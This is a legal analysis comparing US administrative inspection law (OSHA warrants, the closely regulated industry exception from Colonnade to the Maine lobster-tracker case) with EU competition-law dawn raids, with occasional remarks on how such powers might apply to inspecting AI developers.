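The owner of the fourteenth foundry refuses to let the inspector in. OSHA applies to a judge for a warrant, explaining why it chose foundries and how it compiled the list and made the draw, and showing that this foundry was drawn. The judge checks that the law authorises the inspection and that OSHA followed its plan, and can issue the warrant even if the foundry has a spotless safety record. If the inspector had visited the foundry out of turn after a quarrel with the owner, the judge should refuse the warrant, unless OSHA had separate evidence of a violation.

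The government's application in Barlow's case would have been a poor model. The government stated that the visit was part of an inspection programme, but did not describe the programme or explain why Barlow's fell within it.

Employers still challenge these plans. Lion Technology (2025), a compliance training company, reports that a New Jersey employer refused entry and then asked a federal court to cancel the warrant. The court upheld OSHA's authority and accepted that the agency could choose workplaces at random or using some kinds of relevant statistics. Choosing is easier when an industry is small, and a regulator of leading AI developers could inspect each of them in turn.

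### After a refusal

The Supreme Court had said that OSHA could get warrants without warning the company, but the agency needed more than two years to establish that power, which Congress could have granted in one sentence of the Act. Six months after the ruling, a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that OSHA's regulations did not allow such warrants. OSHA amended the regulations in December 1978 without inviting public comment, and the judge rejected the amendment for that reason. An appeals court agreed in April 1980, although another appeals court had taken OSHA's side. OSHA then followed the full rulemaking procedure, considered 130 comments, and issued *Obtaining Warrants on an Ex Parte Basis and Prior to Attempting Entry* (1980), which took effect that November.

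When an employer objects to an inspection, the 1980 rule, 29 CFR 1903.4, requires the inspector to stop or to continue only with the parts that nobody objects to. The inspector asks the reason for the objection and reports to the local director, who consults the department's lawyers. The lawyers decide whether to seek a warrant, and the preferred method under the rule is to obtain the warrant without notice to the employer.

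OSHA had evidence that giving notice delayed inspections. Of fifteen contested warrant proceedings that its New York lawyers reported on since the Supreme Court's ruling, three had taken three months, one had taken four, and another was still undecided after eight. In Dallas, hearings delayed inspections by between ten and sixty days. Commenters on the rule also described how employers used the time. Some shut down equipment when an inspector arrived and restarted it afterwards. One commenter submitted a memo about the following week's inspection in which a company reminded its staff, "You have the advantage of time".

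Even a warrant obtained without notice to the employer does not fully restore surprise if the inspector has already visited the site. OSHA's lawyers may therefore get a warrant before the first visit if they think it necessary, for example because the employer has refused entry before, the site is far from the office, or the inspection needs special equipment or outside experts. Inspectors who carry such a warrant are supposed to ask for consent first and show the warrant only if the employer refuses.

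If an employer refuses entry even when OSHA has a warrant, OSHA's policy is to go back to court and ask for the employer to be held in contempt, although an appeals court had indicated that inspectors could use force to carry out a warrant. An employer who resists the warrant and asks a judge to cancel it risks contempt. It is safer to admit the inspector and contest the warrant afterwards, first before the commission that hears challenges to OSHA's citations and then in an appeals court, but by then the inspector has seen the premises. In 1981, Maczynski still listed as an open question whether OSHA could use evidence from an unlawful inspection.

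A company can contest a subpoena more easily than a warrant of this kind, because the judge hears only the agency before issuing the warrant and the company can object only later.

### Did employers consent?

Maczynski reports that in the first three to four months after the ruling, OSHA attempted about 11,000 inspections, and fewer than 500 employers demanded a warrant. In its 1980 rule, OSHA put the refusal rate at about 2.5%, or almost 1,400 refusals a year. Although the Environmental Law Reporter had noted some talk in industry of demanding warrants for every inspection, the majority's prediction was right, at least for the first two years.

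Stevens's prediction that refusals would increase is harder to assess, because there is no earlier rate to compare with these figures.

The figures in Justice Clark's 1967 dissent help explain why so few employers refused. San Francisco made it a crime to keep a housing inspector out, while Portland, Oregon, ran a voluntary programme of home inspections.

| Inspections | Visits | Refusals | If the occupant refused |
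|---|---|---|---|
| Portland homes, 1966 | 16,171 | 2,540 (about 16%) | The inspector had to accept it |
| San Francisco housing, 1965–66 | More than 62,000 | Fewer than 10 | The city could prosecute |
| OSHA, first months after the 1978 ruling | About 11,000 | Fewer than 500 (under 5%) | OSHA could seek a warrant |
| OSHA, 1980 | About 56,000 a year, as the refusal rate implies | Almost 1,400 a year (about 2.5%) | OSHA could seek a warrant |

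Clark thought the Court's ruling would make every city like Portland. Employers facing OSHA instead behaved much more like the people of San Francisco, presumably because they knew a refusal would only postpone the inspection. The comparison is rough, since homeowners and employers differ in other ways, but it suggests that people consent far more readily to an inspector who can get in even if they refuse.

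Employers also have selfish reasons to consent. ArentFox Schiff's *What Every Employer Should Know About Challenging an OSHA Search Warrant* advises them that consent is generally the better option. Employers who consent can negotiate the scope and length of the visit, and the firm says they usually get fewer citations and smaller penalties. J. J. Keller warns that OSHA is likely to inspect more thoroughly if it has had to get a warrant. The consent rate is therefore a little less reassuring than it looks, since some employers probably consent to avoid a worse inspection later.

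Refusals still made a good deal of work for OSHA. Between October 1978 and April 1980 judges granted it 918 warrants. In another 305 cases a judge denied the warrant or OSHA's own lawyers declined to ask for one, and 456 more requests were dropped, some because the employer had changed its mind. One critic concluded that judges had turned down about a quarter of requests. OSHA objected that the true share was lower because the 305 included the cases its lawyers had stopped, but it gave no separate count. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether judges approved requests automatically, as Clark had expected, although OSHA did say that they had denied some and narrowed others.

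These numbers are more than forty years old, and OSHA is now smaller. It made 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025. If employers still refused entry at the 1980 rate, OSHA would face about 750 refusals a year.

### When an inspector needs no warrant

Most inspectors rely on consent, which need not be formal. Before the 1978 ruling, an appeals court treated an inspection of a clothing factory as consensual because the plant's president had walked round with the inspector. But consent has to come from the right person. In Camara's San Francisco case, the building's manager could let the inspector into the shared areas but could not consent to an inspection of Camara's rooms.

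Inspectors can also enter without a warrant in an emergency. The Supreme Court's examples in *Camara* included seizing rotten food and imposing a quarantine. Maczynski explains that in workplaces the exception covers dangers likely to kill or seriously injure someone before OSHA could act in the usual way, and accidents that officials must examine quickly to prevent another. A routine inspection would not qualify, because it doesn't have to happen on a particular day.

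Inspectors also don't need a warrant for areas open to the public, such as Barlow's customer area. Some businesses have to pass an inspection before they can open or sell a product, and the Court said in *See* that it was not questioning such licensing schemes. Shipley's *Warrantless Administrative Inspections After Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* traces how that remark grew into the exception for closely regulated industries such as liquor and firearms.

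## Entering without a warrant: closely regulated industries

In a few American industries, which courts call closely regulated, inspectors can enter a business without a warrant even if there is no emergency and the owner objects. Since 1970, the Supreme Court has recognized four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Judges still disagree about which others qualify and how to decide whether an industry does.

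### Liquor and guns

The exception began with a case the government lost. A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party run by a New York catering company noticed a possible breach of the liquor tax law. Agents came back during another party and asked the company's president to open the locked liquor storeroom. He refused and asked whether they had a warrant. They said they did not need one, and an agent broke the lock. The agents took bottles they apparently suspected the company of refilling.

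In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), a company sued to get back bottles of liquor that officials had seized. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority accepted that Congress had broad power to decide how officials may inspect liquor businesses, because governments had supervised them for centuries. An English law of 1660 let officials enter breweries on demand. In 1791, the year the Fourth Amendment was ratified, Congress gave federal officers similar powers over distilleries.

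But Congress had not authorised agents to break locks. It had set a $500 fine for refusing them entry, and the majority held that the fine was the only remedy for agents without a warrant. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out in dissent that $500 would buy only four or five cases of spirits, so a dealer hiding a large illegal stock would willingly pay it.

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972) the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception to firearms. A Treasury agent and a city policeman visited a pawnbroker who had a federal licence to sell sporting weapons, and asked him to unlock his gun storeroom. When the pawnbroker asked about a warrant, the agent gave him a copy of the section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that allowed inspections during business hours. He read it and said, "Well, that's what it says, so I guess it's okay." The agent found two sawed-off rifles that the pawnbroker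 had no licence to possess.

An appeals court had thrown out the evidence because it thought the pawnbroker had given in to a claim of authority and had not consented. The Supreme Court held that the search was lawful whether or not he consented, because a valid statute authorised it and limited its time, place and scope.

The justices admitted that federal control of guns had a much shorter history than control of liquor. They relied instead on the importance of controlling guns and on the need for surprise. A fire inspector can usually wait for a warrant because faults in a building are hard to hide or repair quickly, but gun inspections deter violations only if they are unannounced and perhaps frequent. The justices also thought the dealer lost little privacy, since anyone who accepts a federal gun licence knows that inspections come with it.

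### What the mine safety law got right

When the Supreme Court required warrants for workplace-safety inspections in 1978, it described closely regulated businesses as those with a long tradition of government supervision. In 1981 it had to decide whether a business could count as closely regulated without that tradition.

In July 1978 a federal inspector visited the quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company in Wisconsin to check whether it had corrected 25 safety violations found in an earlier inspection. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, told him to stop unless he got a warrant. The inspector issued a citation, and the government went to court for an order forbidding further refusals. The trial judge sided with Dewey because Congress had regulated quarries only since 1966.

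In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, with only Justice Potter Stewart dissenting. The majority reasoned that a warrant protects an owner from arbitrary inspections, and that a statute can give the same protection if Congress drafts it carefully. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 did so in several ways:

- Inspectors had to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Mines that gave off explosive gases got visits at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days. Inspectors also had to return to check on past violations and respond to miners' complaints.
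- The government had to publish the safety standards and tell operators about any new ones it proposed, so operators knew what inspectors would look for.
- Inspectors could not force their way in. If an operator refused, the government had to ask a federal court for an injunction, and the operator could tell the judge that the inspection went too far or ask for special protection. In an earlier case a court had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential.

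The workplace-safety law had none of the first group of rules.

The majority also said that the test is how pervasive and regular the regulation is, and that its age is often relevant but not decisive. If age were decisive, Congress could never authorise warrantless inspections of a new and dangerous industry, however well it wrote the law. The majority's example was nuclear power, and the point would matter just as much for AI.

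A mine operator who stopped an inspection could get a judge to consider the objection, but might still have to pay a penalty. An administrative law judge had upheld a $1,000 penalty against Dewey's company for stopping the inspection, and the company was still appealing it when the Supreme Court ruled.

### Burger's three conditions

Joseph Burger ran a junkyard in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart and sold the parts. On 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers arrived and asked for his licence and his "police book", the record of vehicles and parts that New York law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers said they would inspect the yard, and he did not object. They copied vehicle identification numbers, checked them on a police computer and arrested him for possessing stolen property.

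New York's highest court held that the inspection law was really a way for the police to search for evidence of crime. In *New York v. Burger* (1987) the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and set out the test that courts still use. If a business is closely regulated, a warrantless inspection is reasonable when it meets three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulation.
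2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further the regulation.
3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant. The law must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The majority found the first condition easily met, since thieves had stolen more than 130,000 cars in New York State in 1976 and junkyards were a major market for stolen parts. On the second, it thought surprise was necessary because stolen parts pass through a yard quickly. It found the third met because the law allowed inspections only during business hours, only at vehicle dismantlers and similar businesses, and only of the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered.

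The New York law was a much looser substitute for a warrant than the mine safety law. It set no minimum or maximum number of visits, and the majority said in a footnote that the law did not need to. It also gave the police no rule for choosing which yards to inspect. Officers had apparently picked Burger's from a list that detectives had compiled, but nobody could say why they went there that day.

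Justice William Brennan, who had joined the majority in Dewey's case, dissented. He noted that a dismantler had only to register, pay a fee, display the registration, keep the book and allow inspections. No rule covered the condition of the yard or how to run it. New York City had similar or stricter rules for bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths and sidewalk cafes, so if Burger's trade counted as closely regulated, nearly every trade would. He also thought the search had nothing to do with regulation, because Burger had admitted breaking the rules before it began. The officers had also checked the serial numbers of a wheelchair and a walking frame.

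Five years later, in *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution. An inspection law that passes the federal test can therefore still fail in a state court.

### Why hotels were different

Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners sued the city in 2003 and won in the U.S. Supreme Court by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

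The majority began with the rule for ordinary businesses. Without the owner's consent, an emergency or a similar exception, an inspection is constitutional only if the owner has a chance to obtain precompliance review. Hotel owners in Los Angeles had no such chance, because the police could arrest on the spot anyone who refused an inspection.

The majority did not think this would hinder the police much. An officer could fill in a simple subpoena form at the front desk, and a judge or other neutral official would get involved only if the owner objected. An officer who suspected that the owner would alter the register in the meantime could guard it. Justice Antonin Scalia called this idea "equal parts 1984 and Alice in Wonderland", since it protected a register from inspection by letting the police seize it.

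As a fallback, the city argued that hotels are closely regulated. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years, and that each posed a clear and significant risk to the public welfare, while hotels did not. Hotels had to get a licence, collect taxes, post their rates and change the sheets. But every business in Los Angeles needed a licence, and the other rules did not form a comprehensive scheme that would lead an owner to expect inspections.

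The hotels would have won even if they had counted as closely regulated, because the ordinance failed the second and third conditions of the test. It didn't limit which hotels the police searched or how often. The majority also rejected the argument that owners would falsify their records if they could ask for a review before a search, because the police could get a warrant without telling the owner.

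Scalia objected that this last point would have defeated the government in the earlier cases too, because inspectors could have got secret warrants for mines and junkyards. His objection is hard to answer. The Court deferred in Dewey's case to Congress's view that warrants would get in the way, but in the hotel case it decided for itself that they would not. A government that wants warrantless access today should expect judges to ask why a secret warrant would not be enough.

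The exception also affects what happens to an owner who refuses, as a comparison of the five laws shows.

| Business | Consequence of refusing an inspector | Result in the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Liquor sellers | $500 fine | Inspections lawful, but agents could not break in |
| Gun dealers | Criminal prosecution | Inspections lawful |
| Mines and quarries | Citation, penalty and a suit for an injunction | Inspections lawful |
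| Vehicle dismantlers | Criminal prosecution for a misdemeanour | Inspections lawful |
| Los Angeles hotels | Criminal prosecution for a misdemeanour | Inspections unlawful without a chance of review |

New York's junkyard law and the Los Angeles ordinance both made it a crime to refuse an inspection, and neither let the owner object to a neutral official first. The Court upheld the junkyard law and struck down the ordinance. So a legislature may be able to punish refusal immediately if the business is closely regulated, but otherwise it has to let the owner object first.

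### Lobster boats and kennels

Lower courts had been far more willing than the Supreme Court to add industries to the list. Scalia's dissent cited decisions covering pharmacies, massage parlours, commercial fishing, day-care centres, nursing homes, jewellers, barbershops and rabbit dealers. After the ruling, Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* suggested that the Court appeared to be restricting the doctrine. Decisions since then have been mixed.

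In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court took the narrower approach and revived kennel owners' challenge to Kansas's inspections of dog kennels after a trial judge had dismissed it. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary, the appeals court emphasised that the industry had no long tradition of regulation and that the rules did not clearly warn owners of unannounced inspections. It also revived a claim that the state had unlawfully made owners give up their Fourth Amendment rights in exchange for a licence. The court did not strike down the inspections, but licensing the industry was no longer enough for the state to win.

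The most important recent case on access to data came from Maine, which required lobstermen with federal permits to put electronic trackers on their boats. According to Courthouse News, the trackers report a boat's position every minute at sea and every six hours in dock, and the crew cannot turn them off. They can also record sound, but Maine denies using this feature. The state wants the data to estimate lobster stocks and police its offshore waters.

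Five lobstermen sued, and in November 2025 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled against them. The judges found that the rule left officials no choice about whom to track, intruded very little, and was clear enough about when tracking happened and what it covered, according to Noyes (2025), *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*. One of the lobstermen, Frank Thompson, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it declined on 5 October 2026, Whittle (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not mean the justices agree with it.

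The ruling is narrower than it looks because each side had conceded an important point. According to the state's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Maine conceded that tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that theirs was a closely regulated industry. The appeals court therefore applied the three conditions without having to decide whether lobster fishing counts as closely regulated after the hotel case.

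Thompson's lawyers complained that the trackers kept reporting even when a lobsterman was using his boat privately. They also argued that the courts should have applied the Supreme Court's criminal cases on GPS tracking, and that two other appeals courts would have done so (inversecondemnation's *New cert petition* (2026), a blog post from Thompson's own law firm). Their *Thompson Reply* (2026) warned that the government could now require constant electronic surveillance as a condition of running any kind of business.

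That warning goes too far, since the ruling applies only to closely regulated industries. But continuous monitoring does fit the third condition uncomfortably well. The Supreme Court wanted inspections to be regular and officials to have little choice about whom to inspect. A device that monitors everyone all the time fully meets both requirements, yet it reveals far more than four visits a year. The condition protects owners from being singled out but does much less to protect a whole industry from heavy surveillance, so the real limit on a compulsory data feed has to come from the rules on what it may contain.

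### Can a legislature create its own exception?

Suppose a state wants to inspect bakeries without warrants, so it passes a law requiring bakers to have a licence, keep detailed records and admit inspectors at any time. When a baker objects ten years later, the state replies that bakers expect inspections because they have been legally required to admit inspectors all that time. On this reasoning, the state can reduce bakers' protection from its inspectors by regulating them more heavily.

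Stewart made this objection in Dewey's case. Under the Court's earlier reasoning, someone who enters a closely supervised trade in effect consents to supervision. But some quarry owners were already in business when Congress began regulating quarries in 1966, so they could hardly have consented by entering the trade. He concluded that although Congress could not exempt inspections of all businesses from the warrant requirement at once, it could now do so "industry by industry". *Thompson v. Wilson*, a comment on the lobster case from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes much the same complaint.

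The majority replied that requiring a long history of regulation would exempt new industries from warrantless inspection, however dangerous they were. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because Stewart would still have let inspectors into nuclear plants and quarries once they had a warrant, which they could get without warning the owner.

A better reply is that the law must meet the three conditions even if the industry is heavily regulated. The state would therefore have to write real limits into its bakery law, and a judge would check them. This is reassuring if judges are as demanding as they were with the mine safety law, but much less so if they accept a law as loose as New York's junkyard law.

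The hotel case added two obstacles. Rules that apply to most businesses do not make one of them closely regulated, and the industry itself must pose a clear and significant risk. A legislature therefore cannot make an industry closely regulated just by writing more rules for it. Brennan had suggested a related limit in Burger's case, that the inspections themselves cannot count as proof of close regulation because that would be "obvious bootstrapping". Los Angeles did not argue that its inspection ordinance made hotels closely regulated.

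Scalia answered that danger had never been the reason for the exception. He argued that a caterer that serves alcohol is not intrinsically dangerous, and that only the expectations of people entering a trade mattered. He was probably right about the older cases, in which the courts discussed owners' expectations at length. But a test based only on expectations would not rule out the bakery law, which is a good reason to prefer the majority's version.

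Justice John Paul Stevens, who had wanted to defer to Congress in the 1978 workplace-safety case, would have avoided this circular reasoning. He thought neither the age of a regulation nor an owner's supposed consent should matter. The Court has never adopted his approach. It would make clearer what the courts are weighing, but it would leave owners relying almost entirely on how closely judges were willing to question the legislature.

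## Unannounced inspections in European competition law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can inspect almost any company without warning or a judge's prior approval, whether or not the company's industry is closely regulated. It uses this power to look for evidence that companies have fixed prices or abused a dominant position in a market. Lawyers call these visits dawn raids, although inspectors often come later in the day, as when they reached the energy-drink maker Red Bull at about two in the afternoon on 20 March 2023.

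*Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) gives the European Commission the power to carry out unannounced inspections when enforcing EU competition law. The Commission could use it to raid an AI developer, but only to investigate a breach of competition law. Its powers over AI models themselves come from the AI Act.

### Letters, visits and homes

Under Article 18, the Commission can send a company a simple request for information or adopt a formal decision that requires the information by a deadline. The company may leave a simple request unanswered, but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Under a formal decision, it also risks a fine for a late or incomplete answer, and possibly a penalty for each day it fails to comply.

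Article 20 makes the same distinction for visits. Inspectors who carry only a written authorisation need the company's consent. If the Commission has ordered the inspection by decision, the company must submit to it. The decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, the date it begins, the penalties for refusing and the company's right to challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Before adopting the decision, the Commission consults the competition authority of the country where it will inspect.

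Article 21 extends the power to other places, including the homes of directors and staff. The Commission must reasonably suspect that business records kept there could help prove a serious breach, and a national judge must authorise each search. Inspectors may examine and copy records, but they may not seal rooms or question people, and the Regulation sets no fine for refusing an inspection.

| Tool | Can the recipient lawfully refuse? | Does a judge have to approve first? |
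|---|---|---|
| Simple written request (Article 18) | Yes, but an answer must not mislead | No |
| Written request by decision (Article 18) | No | No |
| Visit on a written authorisation (Article 20) | Yes | No |
| Inspection ordered by decision (Article 20) | No | Only where national law requires it for the use of force |
| Search of a home (Article 21) | No, but there is no fine | Always |

Red Bull argued that the Commission should have written to it instead of raiding it. The General Court of the European Union, which hears such challenges first, rejected that argument in *Arrêt du Tribunal* (2025). A company that answers a letter falsely risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover, compared with up to 10% for breaking competition law. The judges thought it very unlikely that Red Bull would have volunteered information that could incriminate it. An AI developer that had hidden a serious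 safety failure would face a similar choice, and a fine for lying would deter it only if the consequences of telling the truth were less severe.

### How a raid unfolds

The Red Bull raid began in April 2022, when one of the company's main competitors sent the Commission 80 pages of allegations. The competitor claimed that Red Bull was paying shops to stop selling rivals' larger cans, disparaging those cans to retailers, and agreeing with other producers to limit their sale. The Commission questioned the competitor by telephone and in writing for nearly eleven months. It ordered the inspection on 8 March 2023, and twelve days later its inspectors arrived at Red Bull's offices in Austria, France and the Netherlands on the same afternoon.

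The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2021, revised March 2024) describes how an inspection proceeds. The inspectors prove who they are and hand over a certified copy of the decision. Signing for the copy does not mean agreeing to the inspection. The inspectors don't have to justify the decision or expand on its description of the inspection's subject. Officials from the national competition authority may help them and have the same powers.

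The company may call its lawyers, but the inspectors can enter and choose offices to work in without waiting for them. They will wait only a short time before they start opening files, sealing rooms or asking questions. Red Bull claimed that the inspectors at its headquarters made its staff wait 45 minutes before ringing an outside lawyer, and then allowed the call only on loudspeaker. It also claimed that an inspector hung up the phone when the head receptionist tried to alert security. The Commission denied this account. The General Court did not decide who was right, because misconduct during a raid cannot make the earlier decision to order it unlawful.

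Staff can delete messages in seconds, so inspectors secure data early. They may tell the company to block user accounts or disconnect computers from the network. They can also seal rooms and records, for example overnight. The Commission can fine a company for a broken seal or deleted messages. The duty to preserve evidence continues after the inspectors have left.

The search covers servers, cloud services, laptops and telephones, including employees' own devices if they use them for work and have them on the premises. The inspectors copy data with forensic software and search the copies. Red Bull complained that the inspectors had copied large amounts of data without sorting it first and had refused to disclose their search terms. Eun Hye Kim, a competition law scholar at the University of Leeds, told Courthouse News that the ruling could be seen as an attempt to make wholesale copying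 a normal part of inspections.

A company may have to hand over files even if it keeps them abroad. In April 2024 the Commission raided the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, using a similar power in the EU's law on foreign subsidies. Nuctech objected to handing over e-mails stored in China, but that August the General Court's president refused to suspend the demand. An American AI developer with an office in the EU could not safely assume that inspectors had no power to demand files from its servers in the United States.

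Inspectors may also ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents related to the inspection. If the person had no authority to speak for the company, the Commission gives the company a deadline for correcting the answer. Outside an inspection, the Commission has no general power to take testimony and, under Article 19, can interview only people who agree.

Before the inspectors leave, the company can review the data they have selected and object that an item is privileged or outside the subject of the inspection. The company keeps a copy of whatever goes into the Commission's file, and the inspectors wipe their equipment. If they have not finished, they can take the remaining data to Brussels in a sealed envelope, and the company may attend when they open it and search the data. In the Red Bull case, the inspectors spent five days at the company's offices and then about five and a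 half weeks in Brussels between June and September 2023.

In a 2020 case brought by the cable maker Nexans, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed the Commission to continue a search away from the company's premises, provided it pays any extra costs that arise solely from the move. Red Bull recovered its travel and accommodation costs but not its lawyers' fees. The General Court dismissed its claim for the fees in April 2026, reasoning that the lawyers would probably have attended anyway if the search had continued in Austria (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Antitrust investigations* (2026)). Red Bull has appealed, and EU Law Radar's *Case C-726/26 P, Red Bull v Commission* finds some merit in its argument that the court applied a fixed rule to a question that depends on the facts of each case.

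A raid comes closer than an American inspection warrant to what an AI evaluator needs, because the company must help the inspectors. The Commission expects a company to run commands on its systems, provide administrator access and report how its staff carried out the inspectors' requests. This is the Commission's own reading of its powers, and the help is only for finding existing records. Article 20 does not include a power to test a product, so inspectors could copy an AI developer's safety reports but probably could not make its engineers run a model on new questions.

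### Who may use force

Commission inspectors cannot force their way into a company's premises. In January 1987 the German chemical company Hoechst refused to admit inspectors who were investigating suspected price-fixing in plastics. The Commission imposed a daily penalty, but Hoechst held out until a German court issued a search warrant that spring. When Hoechst challenged the Commission, the Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that inspectors who meet resistance must rely on the national authorities, which have to follow their own country's procedures. It also ruled that a national court may not overrule the Commission on whether an inspection is needed.

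That left national judges unsure how much they could examine. A French court asked about this in a case involving the starch maker Roquette Frères, and the Court of Justice answered on 22 October 2002. Eight weeks later the Council wrote much of the answer into Article 20(8). The national judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the Commission why it suspects the company, how serious the suspected breach is and how the company was involved. But the judge may not demand the Commission's file or question the need for the inspection, and only the EU's own courts can rule on whether the decision is lawful.

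This division prevents the same decision from being lawful in Paris and unlawful in Vienna, which matters when the Commission inspects offices in several countries at once. It also leaves the national judge a fairly small role. A judge can't refuse authorisation merely for doubting that the inspection is necessary.

If the company opposes the inspection, the member state must give the inspectors the help they need, including police where appropriate. The Commission can get a judge's authorisation for this in advance, much as OSHA can get a warrant before its first visit. The police are unnecessary in most raids because companies face fines for refusing.

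### Grounds and subject

An American agency can issue a subpoena just to make sure that a company is obeying the law. For an ordinary raid, the Commission needs sufficiently serious indications to suspect the company of an infringement, and the EU's courts check that it had them if the company challenges the inspection decision. The indications may come from a single interested source. In the Red Bull case, all sixteen documents that the Commission produced came from a competitor or were records of conversations with it, and the General Court still upheld the decision in full.

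The decision must also describe the suspected conduct, the sector and the company's presumed role clearly enough for the company to know what it has to show the inspectors. It doesn't have to define the market exactly, give the dates of the suspected infringement or reveal the evidence. The judges accept this vagueness because a raid comes early in an investigation, when the Commission is still trying to find out what happened.

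Several companies have won at least part of a case on these grounds:

- Nexans persuaded the General Court in 2012 that the Commission had grounds to suspect collusion only over high-voltage underwater and underground cables, although its decision covered electric cables in general. The court annulled the rest.
- The German railway company Deutsche Bahn won in the Court of Justice in 2015. The Commission had raided it over electricity supplied to trains, but before the raid it had also told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary. They found documents about the subsidiary, and the Commission relied on them to order further raids. The court annulled the decisions behind those further raids. Inspectors may act on evidence of another infringement if they come across it by chance, but here they had known what to look out for.
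- The French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché won in 2023. The Commission had raided them in 2017 after interviewing suppliers, and it had not recorded the interviews as EU rules require. The Court of Justice held that the Commission therefore could not rely on them as grounds for suspicion, and annulled the inspection decisions.
- Michelin won in part in July 2025. The General Court found no sufficiently serious indications of price coordination on tyres before 16 January 2019 and annulled the decision for that earlier period, so the Commission cannot use evidence from it (European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025)).

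According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*, the Michelin case also revealed that the Commission had looked for suspects by screening "hundreds of thousands" of companies' earnings calls for signs of price signalling between them, and the court accepted the method. A regulator of AI developers could screen public safety reports in the same way and raid a company whose claims seemed inconsistent.

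The Commission can also inspect companies without suspecting any particular one. Under Article 17, it may open an inquiry into a whole sector, and carry out inspections as part of it, if rigid prices or other circumstances suggest that competition there is not working. In January 2008, it raided several drug makers at the start of an inquiry into the pharmaceutical industry. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the neutral inspection plans that American judges accept, but the Commission must still have some reason to think something is wrong in the sector.

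### What a company may hold back

Companies have some protection against self-incrimination in Europe but none in the United States. The Court of Justice set the limits of the European protection in 1989, in a case about a written demand for information sent to the French chemical producer Orkem. The Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove an infringement. But it cannot force the company to admit the infringement, because proving it is the Commission's job. For example, it could ask who attended a meeting of tyre makers and when, but it could not make a company answer "How did you agree to raise prices there?"

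The Orkem rule would help an AI developer only a little, because it would not let the developer withhold its existing test results and internal messages.

Legal privilege is much narrower in the EU than in the United States. EU law protects a company's communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in Europe, if they concern the company's defence, but not those with its own staff lawyers. In 2003 inspectors at a British site of the chemical group Akzo Nobel found e-mails between a manager and one of the group's in-house lawyers, a member of the Dutch bar. The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that such e-mails are not privileged, because a lawyer who depends on an employer cannot be as independent as an outside one.

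In the American case of Upjohn, the company's own general counsel led the internal investigation. Under the Akzo rule, which does not protect communications with in-house lawyers, Commission inspectors could probably have read much of what employees told the lawyers. An American AI developer whose in-house lawyers investigate a safety incident could therefore withhold their notes from a US agency but might have to show them to Commission inspectors during a competition raid on its European office.

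### Review afterwards in place of a warrant

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers business premises, but the European Court of Human Rights accepts that a search without a warrant can be lawful if a court can examine it thoroughly afterwards.

Czech competition officials raided the bakery company Delta Pekárny in 2003 without a court's permission, and the authority fined it for not letting them examine everything they wanted. Czech judges considered the fine, but none of them reviewed whether the raid had been necessary or whether its length and scope were reasonable. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that, without such a review, the raid had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

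A warrant does not make up for a lack of later review either. French officials had a judge's permission when they raided the construction companies Vinci and GTM in 2007 and took many electronic files, including correspondence with lawyers. The French judge who heard the companies' complaint accepted that some of the correspondence was privileged but did not examine it or order the officials to return it. The Strasbourg court found a violation here too, in 2015.

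Deutsche Bahn argued that the Commission should need a warrant. The Court of Justice rejected this in its 2015 judgment. Drawing on the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, it reasoned that a warrant was unnecessary because EU judges can review both the legal and the factual basis of an inspection afterwards.

An American court would probably not accept this system. Competition law applies to nearly every business, so the exception for closely regulated industries would not help the Commission, and the Los Angeles hotel ruling would require precompliance review. The Commission is the investigator and issues the inspection decision itself, and a company that defies the decision immediately risks a fine.

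Some of the American reasons for requiring a warrant apply less strongly to a Commission raid. Unlike Camara, a company facing a raid does not have to risk punishment to find out what the inspectors may look for. It receives a decision that describes the subject of the inspection and states the company's right to go to court. It can let the inspectors in and still challenge the decision.

When inspectors arrive, the company doesn't learn why the Commission suspects it. Red Bull sued to find out, and the Commission had to produce a summary of its evidence on 26 February 2025, about 23 months after the raid. Only Red Bull lawyers who had signed a confidentiality undertaking could see it.

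If an employer objects to an inspection, OSHA must go to a judge first, but a random draw from a fair list is enough to justify a warrant. The Commission does not have to go to a judge, but for an ordinary raid it needs evidence against the particular company. So an American employer with a spotless record has to accept inspections that a European competition authority could not order. It is hard to say which system protects companies better overall, because a judge's prior check prevents some bad inspections, while the European courts apply a stricter test but only after the inspection.

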